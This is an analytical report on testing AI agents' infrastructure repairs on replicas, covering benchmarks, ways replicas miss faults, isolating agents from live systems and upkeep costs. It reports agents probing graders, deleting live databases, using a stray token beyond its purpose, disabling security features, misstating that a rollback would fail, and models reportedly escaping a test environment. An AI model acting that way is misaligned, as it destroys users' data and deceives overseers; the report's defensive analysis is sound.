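Agents often repaired a fault they had misunderstood. They succeeded 68 to 89 percent of the time after a correct diagnosis, and 22 to 62 percent of the time after a wrong one. Sometimes they recognized a symptom and knew a remedy that happened to work. Other times they saw that the fault was still there and changed their minds. A successful test on a replica is therefore stronger evidence that the fix works than that the diagnosis behind it is right. If the diagnosis is wrong, the fault may come back.

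Clark and colleagues used models from early 2026, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones do better. *InfraBench* ran several models in Claude Code on 12 repair and setup tasks. Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.6 percent on average, while the newer Fable 5 scored 89.2 percent and completed 28 of 36 attempts perfectly.

Across all 18 combinations of agent and model in *InfraBench*, agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether the system worked again and 80.9 percent of those on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart. They passed only 38.9 percent of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, though these came from just two tasks. An agent might correct a network setting in memory without saving it, so the fault returns at the next restart. On a replica, operators can catch this by restarting the machine before they approve the fix.

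### Harm done along the way

*InfraBench* also used an AI model to search the agents' logs for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Twenty-two were attempts to look at the grading system or the solutions. The other five could have done real damage. For example, one agent deleted a database node's live data, and others switched off a security feature on seven machines because of a single faulty rule. The true number may be higher, since the logs were incomplete and the model may have missed some dangerous commands.

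Agents can also do damage before they propose a fix. In one task, they had to recover a database from its log of recent changes. Opening the database could make it discard information in that log, and 13 of the 18 combinations opened it at least once without saving a copy first. If that information were lost on the live system, testing the finished fix on a replica wouldn't bring it back. An agent should do any risky investigation on a replica too.

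### What retrying adds

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps to let an agent try another repair when one fails. After each attempt, the agent checks whether the alarm has cleared, users' requests succeed and all parts of the system are healthy. If any check fails, it undoes its changes, starting with the latest, and tries something else, up to nine times.

They used the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, an older benchmark, and the now outdated model GPT-4o.

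| Method | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retry without undoing the failed attempt | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Failed attempts left the cluster in a worse state, so retrying helped little unless the agent undid them first. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the increase from three solved to nine is large.

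Chen and colleagues score the severity of a fault as a weighted sum of alarms, broken service guarantees and lost machines. The agent keeps a change only if severity is no higher afterwards. In one of their examples, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Customers would have experienced the worse fault on a live system, but not on a replica.

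Operators can also reset a replica from a snapshot, which restores everything inside the replica but can't take back a message already sent outside. *STRATUS*, by contrast, has to refuse any command it can't reverse, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or outside systems.

More attempts also give an agent more chances to satisfy a weak check. On ITBench, another benchmark, *STRATUS* with GPT-4o solved 9 of 18 problems. But in 8 ITBench problems, it could make the fault disappear by restarting the failing programs, because the benchmark's artificial fault didn't survive a restart. A wrong setting saved on disk would have survived. The same effect could mislead operators who recreate a fault artificially on a replica.

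### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested an AI agent's fixes on a replica with matching hardware and then followed them on the live system. Cai and colleagues measured what happened after their tests, and their full system repaired 87.4 percent of faults, but they used a simulator and a test application. Microsoft's index service follows changes on live databases, but a conventional tuner proposes those changes, not an AI agent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* finds that the evidence for checking agents' actions and rolling them back comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

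Such a study would be difficult partly because a rejected fix never reaches the live system, so nobody learns whether the rejection was right. Suppose an agent proposes 200 fixes, the replica rejects 60, and 14 of the other 140 cause trouble on the live system. If all 60 rejected fixes were bad, the replica caught 60 of 74 bad fixes, or 81 percent. If 20 of them were good, it caught 40 of 54, or 74 percent, and the operators lost 20 useful fixes. To find out how many rejections were right, researchers would have to apply the rejected fixes to a second system where failures do no harm.

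## What can a replica not reveal?

The shop's larger connection pool passed its test, so the operators start applying it to the forty live servers, restarting them one at a time. The first twenty restarts go well, and those servers' pages are fast again. The database has now reached its limit of 5,000 connections, with 200 from each of the twenty restarted servers and 50 from each of the other twenty. The twenty-first server closes its 50 old connections and tries to open 200 new ones, but the database accepts only 50. The server keeps trying to open the rest and never finishes starting. The stock count, which also needs a connection, fails.

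The agent was right that the connection pool was too small. But raising it from 50 to 200 on each of the 40 live application servers would increase the total from 2,000 connections to 8,000, above the database's limit of 5,000. The replica matched the live system's hardware, software and settings, but it had only one application server, which could use the whole limit. The fix would have failed on the replica if the operators had set its database limit to 5,000 / 40 = 125. A pool of 100 would have passed that test. It would also have covered the roughly 60 connections each server needs, and 40 such pools total 4,000, which is within the live limit.

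Operators can scale down a limit like this only if they know it matters, and even a good replica differs from a live system in more ways than size. The outages described below followed changes, tests or accidents that did not involve an AI agent's fix, but such a fix could fail for the same reasons.

### Faults that appear only at full size

Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues (2017) use the term "scalability bugs" for hidden bugs that typically cause trouble in large deployments but not in small or medium ones.

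OpenAI's services were down for about four hours in December 2024 because of a problem that testing on a staging cluster had not revealed. The company had installed a new telemetry service to collect measurements from its machines. The staging test showed no problems because the harm occurred only in clusters above a certain size. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison, 2024), every machine in a cluster began sending resource-intensive requests to the servers that control the cluster, and those requests used more resources in larger clusters.

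If the load each machine creates is proportional to the number of machines, the total load is proportional to the square of that number. A cluster with 100 times as many machines then creates 10,000 times the load. Testing at two small sizes and extrapolating in a straight line doesn't help much. With 10 machines the load would be 100 units and with 20 it would be 400, so a straight line gives 29,800 units for 1,000 machines, when the actual load would be 1,000,000.

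Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) describes this kind of overload as extremely common in incidents and cites earlier cases at Cloudflare, Rogers and Slack.

A repair can also introduce a scalability bug. UC Santa Cruz OSPO's *ScaleBugs* (2023), a project that packages such bugs for others to reproduce, includes one from the database Apache Ignite. After developers fixed an earlier bug, inserting 30,000 entries took about 130 seconds instead of one. A test with only a few entries could easily have missed this.

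Renting thousands of machines for every test would be too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to run large clusters on little hardware. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) tested distributed software at up to 512 nodes on a single 16-core PC. That may be enough to reveal resource use that grows too steeply as nodes are added. But 512 nodes is still well short of the thousands of machines in OpenAI's outage, and someone has to adapt the method to the software being tested.

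### Users who react

A replay sends the recorded requests at the recorded times no matter how the replica behaves, but real users and programs give up or try again if an answer takes too long.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference this makes in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program on the same machine then reduces the server's capacity to 600. Requests time out, clients resend them, and the load rises to 1,400. When the other program stops, the server's capacity returns to 1,000, but this is less than the new load, so requests keep timing out and clients keep resending them.

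On a replica with replayed traffic, the load would have stayed at 700 requests a second. If the disturbance lasted a minute, the backlog would grow by 100 requests a second and reach 6,000. Once capacity returned, the replica would have 300 requests a second to spare and clear the backlog in 20 seconds. A fix that causes such a disturbance, perhaps by starting a heavy background job, would look slightly slow on the replica but could stop the live system for hours.

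This is a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone. Such failures are rare, but they often cause the cloud outages that make the news. Huang and colleagues studied 22 of them at 11 organizations and found that they accounted for at least four of the 15 major outages at AWS in a decade. One incident at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45 percent of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations, or undetected bugs.

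They also calculate how much load a system can carry without this risk. In the simplest case,

safe load = normal capacity / largest possible amplification

If clients retry at most once, each request can become two, so a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second is safe below 500. At 700 it seems healthy, but a large enough disturbance can push it into overload. If an agent responds to occasional errors by proposing four retries instead of one, each request can become five, and the safe load falls to 200. If the replay contains only brief errors, the replica will show an improvement, because more requests eventually succeed.

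A longer queue can be just as misleading. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up after five seconds and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then lowered it again. The server recovered when its queue could hold 35 requests, but not when it could hold 150.

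The server takes 3.5 seconds to work through a full queue of 35 requests but 15 seconds to work through a full queue of 150. With the longer queue, by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up on it. An agent that sees the server rejecting requests during short bursts might well propose the longer queue. In a replay of one such burst, the server would reject fewer requests, so the fix would pass.

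Metastable failures also complicate the four-step proof described earlier. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the concept, as saying that the root cause is the feedback loop rather than the trigger. Suppose a background job set off a retry storm on the live system. On a replica with retrying clients, the storm appears when the job runs, disappears when the agent removes the job and the operators reset the replica, and returns when they put the job back. The fix passes, but the feedback loop is still there, and a burst of customers could start another storm.

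### Requests that nobody recorded

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends replay for comparing rules that assign work to AI coding agents. In a replay of eleven weeks of recorded work, a rule that weighed four factors performed within 0.1 percent of a simple sort by priority, so Jarmak had no reason to build the four-factor rule.

Testing on a replica can't recover work that was never recorded. Jarmak lists requests that users didn't submit because the old system was slow, tasks that operators handled by hand, and work that somebody rejected before it reached the queue. Nor can a replica show how a live change affects what arrives later, since a faster system may attract more work.

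The shop's recording has the same gap. Some customers gave up during the slow evening, so the pages they would have opened next are missing. Others reloaded a slow page, so their requests appear twice. If the fix works, fewer customers will give up, which will add to the live load, and fewer will reload, which will reduce it. The recording alone can't show which effect is larger.

Jarmak suggests checking the result on data from a later period that nobody used while developing the change, then moving to shadow mode and then a canary release. Like the shop's second recording, the later data still come from the old system, so only a live trial shows how people respond to the new one. Jarmak presents replay for fleets of agents as a reasonable transfer from other fields, but has no controlled experiment to confirm it.

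### Faults that need time

Suppose a fix makes a program fail to release 10 MB of memory every hour. On a server with 16 GB to spare, that would cause a crash after about 1,600 hours, or 67 days. A two-hour test on a replica would show a loss of 20 MB, which is easy to mistake for normal variation.

A test on a replica can miss a failure that happens only later. For example, an agent might speed up connections by storing another service's current certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity. The fix works on the replica and then on the live system, but fails when the service replaces its certificate, which has a fixed expiry date.

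A short test on a replica is unlikely to reveal how a fix handles rare hardware faults. If a certain disk error occurs once in 10,000 days of operation, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a replica that runs for one day. Across forty live servers, it will occur about once every 250 days. A fix that handles the error badly will almost certainly pass the replica test and will probably cause trouble on the live system within a year or two.

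Latent errors, such as the write-protected database files in the Rutgers study, also have no visible effect until a later event. Even a short delay can mislead. In OpenAI's outage, each machine had temporarily stored the network addresses of other services and kept using them for a while after the control servers failed. The failures therefore became visible only after the company had begun installing the change everywhere.

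One successful restart is weak evidence of how the tenth will go. Jarmak describes experiments in which Vogel and colleagues (2024) repeatedly killed parts of three stream-processing systems. The effect changed from one failure to the next, and a test that ended after the first recovery would have missed that change.

### Neighbours that answer as they did before

A replica usually can't include a payment company or another organization's network, so operators imitate them, often with recorded replies. As with JustRunIt's recorded delays, the imitation answers as quickly as before the change, however many requests it gets. An agent might speed up the shop's checkout by sending payment requests in parallel. This could work on the replica, but the real payment company might accept only 100 requests a second from each shop and refuse the rest.

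A replica may not reveal how people will respond when a fix needs someone's approval or changes what customers see. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for testing agents that act on someone's behalf. It warns against using recorded decisions to infer how people would respond to something the recording doesn't contain. For example, a manager who approved a $200 purchase might not approve the agent's new plan to spend $400.

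An outage at Swisscom, the Swiss operator that helped build Aether, shows how a change can harm a service that depends on what was changed. Swisscom made a routine configuration change to improve traffic routing. According to Outshift by Cisco, the company's incubation unit, the change passed all standard laboratory tests and then disrupted the live network. The account comes from Cisco, which was developing a product to prevent such outages, and from Swisscom staff who worked with it.

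*Driving autonomous network operations*, by Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues (2025), gives two causes. The test cases missed a subtle effect on a dependent service. The change also did not copy a route metric, the number routers use to compare paths, when passing routes from one part of the network to another. As a result, some routers sent traffic in a loop.

Swisscom's laboratory used physical equipment, which Auge and colleagues consider the most faithful kind of replica, but that fidelity didn't help detect an effect that no test case covered. A better test could have found the problem there only if the laboratory contained the dependent service, and it's hard to tell from the account whether it did.

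Cisco and Swisscom then recreated the outage in a digital twin during a four-month trial. As in Aether, AI agents planned and ran the tests, and they reported that the change would fail. After a correction, all the tests passed. The result is encouraging, but the developers knew which outage they were looking for. The account has no figures on how many unknown faults the system finds or how many good changes it rejects.

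### The rollout itself

Operators often apply a fix to the replica in one step, but on the live system they have to update the servers one after another, so old and new versions run side by side for a while. Suppose a fix renames a column in a shop's database and updates the program to match. The fix works on a replica with one server, but on the live system, servers still running the old program query a column that no longer exists. It is safer to add the new column first, then update all the servers, and remove the old column last.

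Restarts can cause harm even when nothing else changes, as one of the Rutgers volunteers found with the database. Huang and colleagues collected cases that include a partial outage of an Apache Cassandra database in 2017, which began when its servers restarted one after another. This led to an overload that sustained itself and grew, and the operators had to turn off a feature before the servers could rejoin the cluster.

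A restart is risky partly because it can empty caches. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 percent of requests, the system can serve 3,000. If a restart empties the cache, all 3,000 reach the database and most of them time out. Because the cache fills only when the database answers, it may stay empty. On a replica with one application server and a fortieth of the traffic, the database would receive only 75 requests a second after the same restart, and the cache would soon refill.

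### How far the gaps can be narrowed

Better tests can expose many of these problems. Mirroring live traffic to the replica tests it on current requests, including combinations that an old recording lacks. But users see only the live system's answers, so mirroring doesn't show how they would react to the replica's. To test those reactions, the operators need a load test with simulated clients that time out and retry.

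Isaacs and colleagues argue that such tests can't find metastable failures on their own, because there are too many combinations of queue lengths, timeouts, retry limits and loads to try. They start with a mathematical model that gives answers in seconds, check its predictions in a simulator, and then run the most worrying cases on an emulator, which uses a real communication framework but only imitates the work. In their example, retries made up a 20 percent larger share of requests in the emulator than in the simulator. They stress that these results have little practical value until someone confirms them on the actual system.

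A load test on the live system can cause the failure it is meant to detect. At Twitter, engineers ran one on a busy day, and requests began to pile up in a core service. The service had to spend more time on garbage collection, which frees memory it no longer needs. This slowed it down, so more requests piled up. The operators reduced the load in steps, but the success rate was still falling when the load was back to its pre-test level. The service recovered only after a restart.

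Huang and colleagues later reproduced the same loop in a small test application, so a modest replica can exhibit at least some metastable failures. A load test may miss others. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) points out that some important incidents don't appear as overload.

Simulated clients also add assumptions. Wang and colleagues propose repeating a test with a different simulated person, keeping everything else fixed, and reporting any change in the direction of the result. The shop's operators could likewise test the fix with clients that wait for a response, then with clients that retry after two seconds. If the fix passes only with the clients that wait, the operators need to find out how their real clients behave.

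Testers can replace some of the waiting with fault injection, which means deliberately breaking something. They can kill a server, delay a reply, return a disk error or set the replica's clock forward by a year.

| Gap | What narrows it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Shared limits reduced in proportion; many nodes on one machine | Limits that nobody knows about |
| Users' reactions | Load tests with clients that time out and retry | Changes in what people do once the system is faster |
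| Time | Longer tests, repeated restarts, a clock set forward, injected hardware errors | Slow or rare faults that nobody thought to imitate |
| Outside services | Injected delays and refusals | The other organization's real limits and later changes |
| Rollout | A rehearsal on several servers with old and new versions together | Effects that need all the servers under live load |

### What a pass and a failure mean

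A pass means that the fix cured the fault and did no measured harm with the requests, system size and duration tested. Even under those conditions, the fix may still cause rare errors. If n independent requests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. At 300 requests a second, the shop's replica handles 1,080,000 in an hour, so after an hour without errors the rate could still be as high as 2.8 per million. The forty live servers together receive 12,000 requests a second, so that rate would mean about two errors a minute.

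Operators need to know how the replica differs from the live system to decide whether a result carries over. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers list these differences before interpreting a comparison, including differences in timing, in what testers can observe, and in which actions they can undo. The testers then judge whether each difference leaves the comparison intact, weakens it or makes it invalid. The method is illustrated only with invented examples and has no measurements behind it, but it would have suited the connection pool case. If the operators had listed "one application server instead of forty", they would have had to ask what the forty servers share.

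A failure on the replica gives the operators something specific to investigate, but the fix isn't always to blame. Wang and colleagues distinguish nine possible sources of failure, including the agent, the test environment and the program that evaluates the result. A travel agent is at fault if it proposes a ticket above its budget, but the test environment may be at fault if it lacks a valid rule about accessibility. In Jarmak's example, an AI agent's calls time out because the servers that run its language model are overloaded. The agent retries, which adds to the overload, and the log records an agent failure although the model is as capable as before.

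Operators should check the baseline replica first. If it shows the same new error as the changed replica, the fix probably didn't cause it. If only the changed replica fails, the operators still have to check whether the cause exists on the live system. A network driver that stalls only on virtual machines isn't evidence against a fix for physical servers, so they should repair the replica and repeat the test. If the failure comes from the replica's database limit of 125, the agent could correctly object that the live limit is 5,000. But 125 is one server's share of that limit, so the operators should still reject the pool of 200.

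## How is the agent kept from reaching the live system through the replica?

A replica with more servers, current data and real connections to outside services would have exposed the flaw in the shop's larger connection pool, but it would also have given the agent more ways to reach the live system. A cloned application server has the live database's address and password in its settings, the payment company's key in its memory and customers' names on its disk. An agent with full control of the clone can use all of these.

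On Replit, a service where people build software with an AI agent, a copied app used to include the address of the original's database, so both apps read and changed the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026.

To keep the agent from reaching the live system through the replica, operators make the two differ in certain ways. Most of these differences also make the test a little less realistic.

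### When test work reaches live data

The best-known accident happened on Replit in July 2025. SaaStr, a business community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent, unaware that the app used one database for both testing and real data. By SaaStr's account, the agent saw some queries return nothing and responded by deleting the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing, but nothing enforced the instruction.

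The agent then claimed that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder recovered the data. Replit responded by giving each app separate test and live databases and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent can no longer change the live database, and it can read live data only through a read-only copy that may be slightly out of date.

A separate test database doesn't help if the agent confuses it with the live one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a developer who, while reworking part of a personal website in July 2026, connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool that at the time needed a "shadow database". This is an empty scratch database, not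 a replica, and Prisma wipes it at the start of every run. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. Backups restored only some of the data, so the developer rebuilt the rest from other sources.

In the same month, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data to use in local tests. The agent also ran the tests, and their cleanup step emptied the users table in the live database. What changed afterwards isn't publicly clear. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records similar reports from several developers and notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks.

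In both cases, the command would have been harmless on a disposable database. People can make the same mistake. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026), a customer of the hosting company Railway, reported that the same Prisma command had wiped a live database in May. The report doesn't mention an agent. A more careful agent would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it. Test work is safer if it has no access to the live database's address and password.

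Prisma's newest version no longer uses a scratch database. It also stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). A migration, a script that changes the structure, runs only if the marker matches the version it was written for. This catches many wrong database addresses, but not a mix-up between a live database and its replica, because an exact copy has the same marker. To catch that, operators need to add a label that differs between the two and have every script check it.

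Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products, and its count doesn't show how often agents do the same work safely. The database accidents described here involved coding agents on small projects, not operations agents testing fixes on replicas, and most of the details come from the people and companies affected.

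### Accounts and credentials

According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was doing a routine task in a separate staging environment on April 24, 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, decided to delete a storage volume to get past a problem. It found a Railway access token on the computer and used it to delete the volume that held the live database.

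In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says that the token was in an unrelated file and was meant only for managing web domains. But it gave access to everything in the account. Euronews (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

Railway also offers tokens that work for only one project or environment. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, admits that the setup process didn't make clear which token to choose and that the easiest path gave too much access. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens, covers only the projects a user selects and leaves nothing on disk. An agent could still find an older token elsewhere, as this one did, so Abdelwahab's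 claim that the new connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

A replica should have its own account, with no rights on the live system, and credentials that expire after perhaps an hour. If the operators clone a live server, a separate program has to replace the clone's passwords before the agent gets access. Passwords in the clone's memory are harder to find. The surest way to remove them is to restart the programs with new passwords, but that also empties the caches, which are a main reason to clone a live server.

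Separate accounts can also hide permission errors. If the replica's account can create tables but the live account can't, a fix that creates a table will pass on the replica and then fail on the live system. To avoid this, operators can give the replica's account the same permissions as the live account, but with a different password and access only to the replica.

Leaked credentials can be a problem even if the agent never uses them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine review. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share, and exposed live passwords.

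### Outgoing traffic and outside services

If a live password remains on the replica, the agent can't use it without a network connection to the live system. Operators can put a firewall around the replica that blocks all outgoing traffic except to a short list of addresses. The firewall has to run outside the replica, where the agent can't change it. Isolation can still fail. Forlini (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company.

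Blocked traffic can also change the result of a test. If the firewall silently drops a message, the program may wait 30 seconds for an answer, whereas if the firewall refuses it, the program gets an error at once and may skip that step. On the live system, the same call might succeed in 50 milliseconds. If a fix adds a call to a new service, that call will fail on the replica until the operators allow the address or provide a stand-in.

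A replica always needs stand-ins for payments and email. Suppose the recording from the shop's slow evening contains 4,000 orders. Replaying it on both the changed replica and the baseline could charge customers' cards 8,000 more times and send 8,000 confirmation emails. The operators can connect both replicas to a program that imitates the payment company's responses and to a mail server that stores messages without delivering them. They also have to switch off scheduled jobs that contact anyone else, because a replica running on the first of the month might start sending invoices.

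A stand-in records everything the replica tried to send, although it may lack the payment company's real limits. If the baseline tries to send 4,000 emails and the replica with the fix tries to send 4,100, the fix is probably creating duplicates, and the operators can see this before any customer is affected.

Requests should travel only from the live system to the replica, as in JustRunIt and the Rutgers validation slice, so that the replica's errors can't reach a shopper. However, a copied request may contain a login cookie that still works on the live site, so the copying program should replace the cookie with one that only the replica accepts.

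Partial replicas such as mirrord's lack many of these barriers, so they are better suited to fixes that only read data than to fixes that write it.

### Masked customer data

A firewall can't fully protect customers' data, because the agent needs a connection to its language model, which another company often runs. Anything the agent reads may travel over that connection. Operators therefore mask the data by replacing names, addresses and other personal details with invented values before the agent gets access.

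Masking can change how fast the database runs. Suppose the shop has sent 10 million orders to 1,000 towns, 3 million of them to London. An agent proposes an index on the town column to speed up listing all orders for one town. Without the index, the database takes 10 seconds to read the whole table. The index would let it look up each matching order separately, at 0.02 milliseconds per order.

If the masking program replaces each order's town with a random one, every town has about 10,000 orders. On the replica, the index cuts the time to list any town's orders to 10,000 × 0.02 milliseconds, or 0.2 seconds. On the live database, using the index for London would take 3 million lookups, or 60 seconds, so the query optimizer would ignore it and keep reading the whole table. The fix passes its test, but the live London list is no faster, and the database has an extra index to maintain.

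The masking program could instead replace London with the same invented town every time. The counts stay the same, so the optimizer is likely to choose the same plan as on the live database. The program can use the same list of replacements for recorded requests, which would otherwise refer to customers who no longer exist on the replica. But this protects people less well. Anyone who knows that London is the shop's largest market can work out which invented town replaced it, and may be able to identify a customer from an unusual combination of orders.

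The length of the replacement data matters too. If the program replaces each of 10 million 60-character addresses with four letters, the table shrinks by about 560 MB. It might then fit in the replica's memory even though the live table doesn't fit in the live server's, and every query on it would look faster.

Masking can also remove the fault. If an order crashes the shop's delivery program because the customer's name contains a rare character, an invented name without that character won't crash it. The test can't begin because the fault doesn't appear on the replica before the fix is applied. The operators could design the masking to keep unusual characters, or a person with access to the real record could write an invented one that causes the same crash.

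Masking also makes copy-on-write snapshots use more storage, because it rewrites every block that contains personal data. If those blocks make up 300 GB of a 1,000 GB database, each masked snapshot needs about 300 GB of additional storage. Operators can avoid most of this by masking one snapshot and branching from it for each test. A clone of a running database also has real records in memory, so operators have to restart it after masking the disk.

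An operator can check whether masking has changed a query's plan by getting the live database's plan, without running the query, and comparing that plan with the replica's.

### Backups out of reach

At PocketOS, deleting the volume appeared to the company to delete its backups too. Abdelwahab explains that the command made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate emergency backups at another site. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the direct route the agent used deleted immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that route and now also delays deleting backups.

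Keeping backups separate from the agent affects a test less than the other separations do, unless the fix concerns the backups. Operators can keep backups in an account that the agent can't access, and allow the live system to add new ones but not delete old ones. They also need to know how to restore the data without the agent's help, since SaaStr nearly gave up on its data because it believed what the agent had told it.

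### Who applies the approved fix

Once a fix has passed, a person or program with a different identity from the agent's should apply it to the live system. The agent can then work freely on the replica without holding live credentials. The operators also need to check that the agent hasn't edited the fix since the test, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested file with that of the file they are about to apply.

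Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that has the live password from using it. In July 2026, Prisma was planning a service that would copy the live database, try a migration on the copy and report the result. The service would also be able to back up the live database and run the migration there, so the agent would need only a token to request the work. But if the same token covers both the trial and the live run, the agent could still start a harmful change, so the live run should need someone else's approval.

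Replit already works in a similar way. It can apply an app's database changes to a temporary copy of the live environment, where the user can try them, and it changes the live database only after the user approves. But publishing doesn't copy triggers, which are actions a database performs automatically when data changes, from the agent's own test database to the live one. A fix that depends on a new trigger therefore works in the test database but is incomplete after publishing.

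Separation is also inconvenient, and people may undo it. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user calls separate databases "a little annoying" during active development. Another suggests connecting the live app to the test database, which would recreate the arrangement in which SaaStr lost its data.

Disney's *AURA* agents for streaming recommendations have stricter limits. They change code only in a clone, and they can only read data, from stores kept for analysis rather than the databases that serve viewers. They finish by opening a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review. A named engineer owns the change and is responsible if it breaks something. Each finding includes the viewing sessions behind it, so the engineer can check the evidence and dismiss the proposal.

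Kim and colleagues tested two of the proposed fixes offline, one of them against a clone of the live recommender. Neither fix improved the recommendations that the agents had diagnosed as poor, and neither reached viewers. The system also requires every component to specify which of the company's two streaming platforms it is working on. This rule caught bugs that mixed the platforms' data, though it had seemed redundant. A similar rule requiring components to specify whether they are working on the live system or the replica might have prevented the July 2026 accidents.

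Kim and colleagues don't measure how often these limits prevent harm. Their task is also easier than that of the shop's operators, because a recommender's agents can do useful work by reading logs and writing code. An agent that repairs servers has to restart programs, change settings and sometimes delete data to find out whether its fix works, so it needs a replica it is allowed to damage.

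## What does it cost to keep a replica faithful?

After an agent tries a fix on a replica, someone has to return the replica to a known state. Even an untouched replica needs work, because the live system keeps changing. Engineers install updates, customers place orders, and other companies alter the services the system calls.

No operator appears to have published how much money or how many working hours this upkeep takes in total, for ordinary servers or for a GPU cluster. The published figures are mostly amounts of hardware. For example, JustRunIt needs one test machine per tier, and ByteDance's emulated network runs on four servers. The most detailed account of what makes upkeep expensive comes from Wang and colleagues at Meta, who describe seven years of testing developers' changes on ServiceLab. The machines and data would cost the same if AI agents proposed the changes.

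### Where the money goes

The shop's changed replica and its baseline each need a database server with as much memory as the live one. The shop has one live database server, so testing triples the number it pays for. If the operators test for two hours a day, the extra machines are idle 92 percent of the time.

Meta's demand for test machines also comes in bursts. A dedicated pool would need tens of thousands of machines and a team to run them, and Wang and colleagues say the company can't afford that team.

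GPUs are scarcer and more expensive. A three-hour test on eight GPUs uses 48 GPU-hours if the baseline runs too, and ten repetitions use 480. Repeating tests of AI training is usually too expensive at Meta, so the company runs benchmarks continuously and watches for slowdowns instead. When one appears, a monitoring program lists the changes that might have caused it, and ServiceLab narrows the list by repeatedly halving it. Only the tests in this last step need several trials. With this approach, developers may discover that an agent's fix causes a slowdown only after they have combined it with other changes.

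Another way to save GPU time is to test only the start of a job. Meta's *AI Lab* (2024) describes a framework that compares versions of common machine learning workflows before release. The framework measures the delay between an engineer submitting a training job and the job's first batch of data. Experiments with it during the rollout of a new Python runtime helped cut this delay by up to 40 percent. Such a test can stop at the first batch, but then it can't detect faults that appear later in training.

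A copy-on-write snapshot takes up little storage at first, but it grows as the live data changes. If the shop's database overwrites a different 10 GB of blocks every day, after 30 days the snapshot takes up an extra 300 GB and matches the live database less closely.

Software licences can add to the hardware cost. Some database companies charge by processor core, so a replica with the same processors may need a second licence. Free or cheaper editions for testing sometimes exist, but operators have to check that these have the same features and limits as the live edition.

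Some data is too large to copy for every test. Wang and colleagues consider it economically impractical to copy Meta's social graph, which covers billions of users, for each test. Other services need so much data that loading it onto new machines every time would take too long, so their owners keep permanent test environments with the data already in place.

The stand-ins for neighbouring services need maintenance too. If the shop imitates 12 services, each changes its interface four times a year, and each update takes two hours, the stand-ins take 96 hours of work a year. Meta's largest service calls hundreds of others, which call still more. ServiceLab lets the tested program read from live databases, but discards anything the program tries to write, instead of imitating every service. It also blocks most other calls unless the service's owner has approved them. This saves a lot of upkeep,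 but some code never runs during the test, so ServiceLab can't detect slowdowns in it.

Most of Meta's services are small, and using ServiceLab takes little of their owners' time. A few large services, which use most of the company's machines, take much more. For one ranking service, engineers had to mix recorded requests from different clients in the right proportions. Keeping the mix correct became a burden, and an incorrect mix hid slowdowns, so they now run a separate test for each major client.

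### How fast a replica drifts

Suppose engineers change the shop's live system 20 times a day, and a tool applies each change to the replica as well. If 1 percent of the changes fail to reach the replica, 0.2 differences accumulate daily, or one every five days. If the failures are independent, the chance that the replica still matches exactly after d days is

0.99^(20 × d)

This is about 82 percent after one day, 25 percent after a week and 0.25 percent after 30 days.

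Many differences between the replica and the live system don't affect a particular test. If only one in 20 affects it, the chance that the replica is still good enough for that test after 30 days is about 74 percent. But the operators don't know which differences exist, so they can't tell whether their test is affected.

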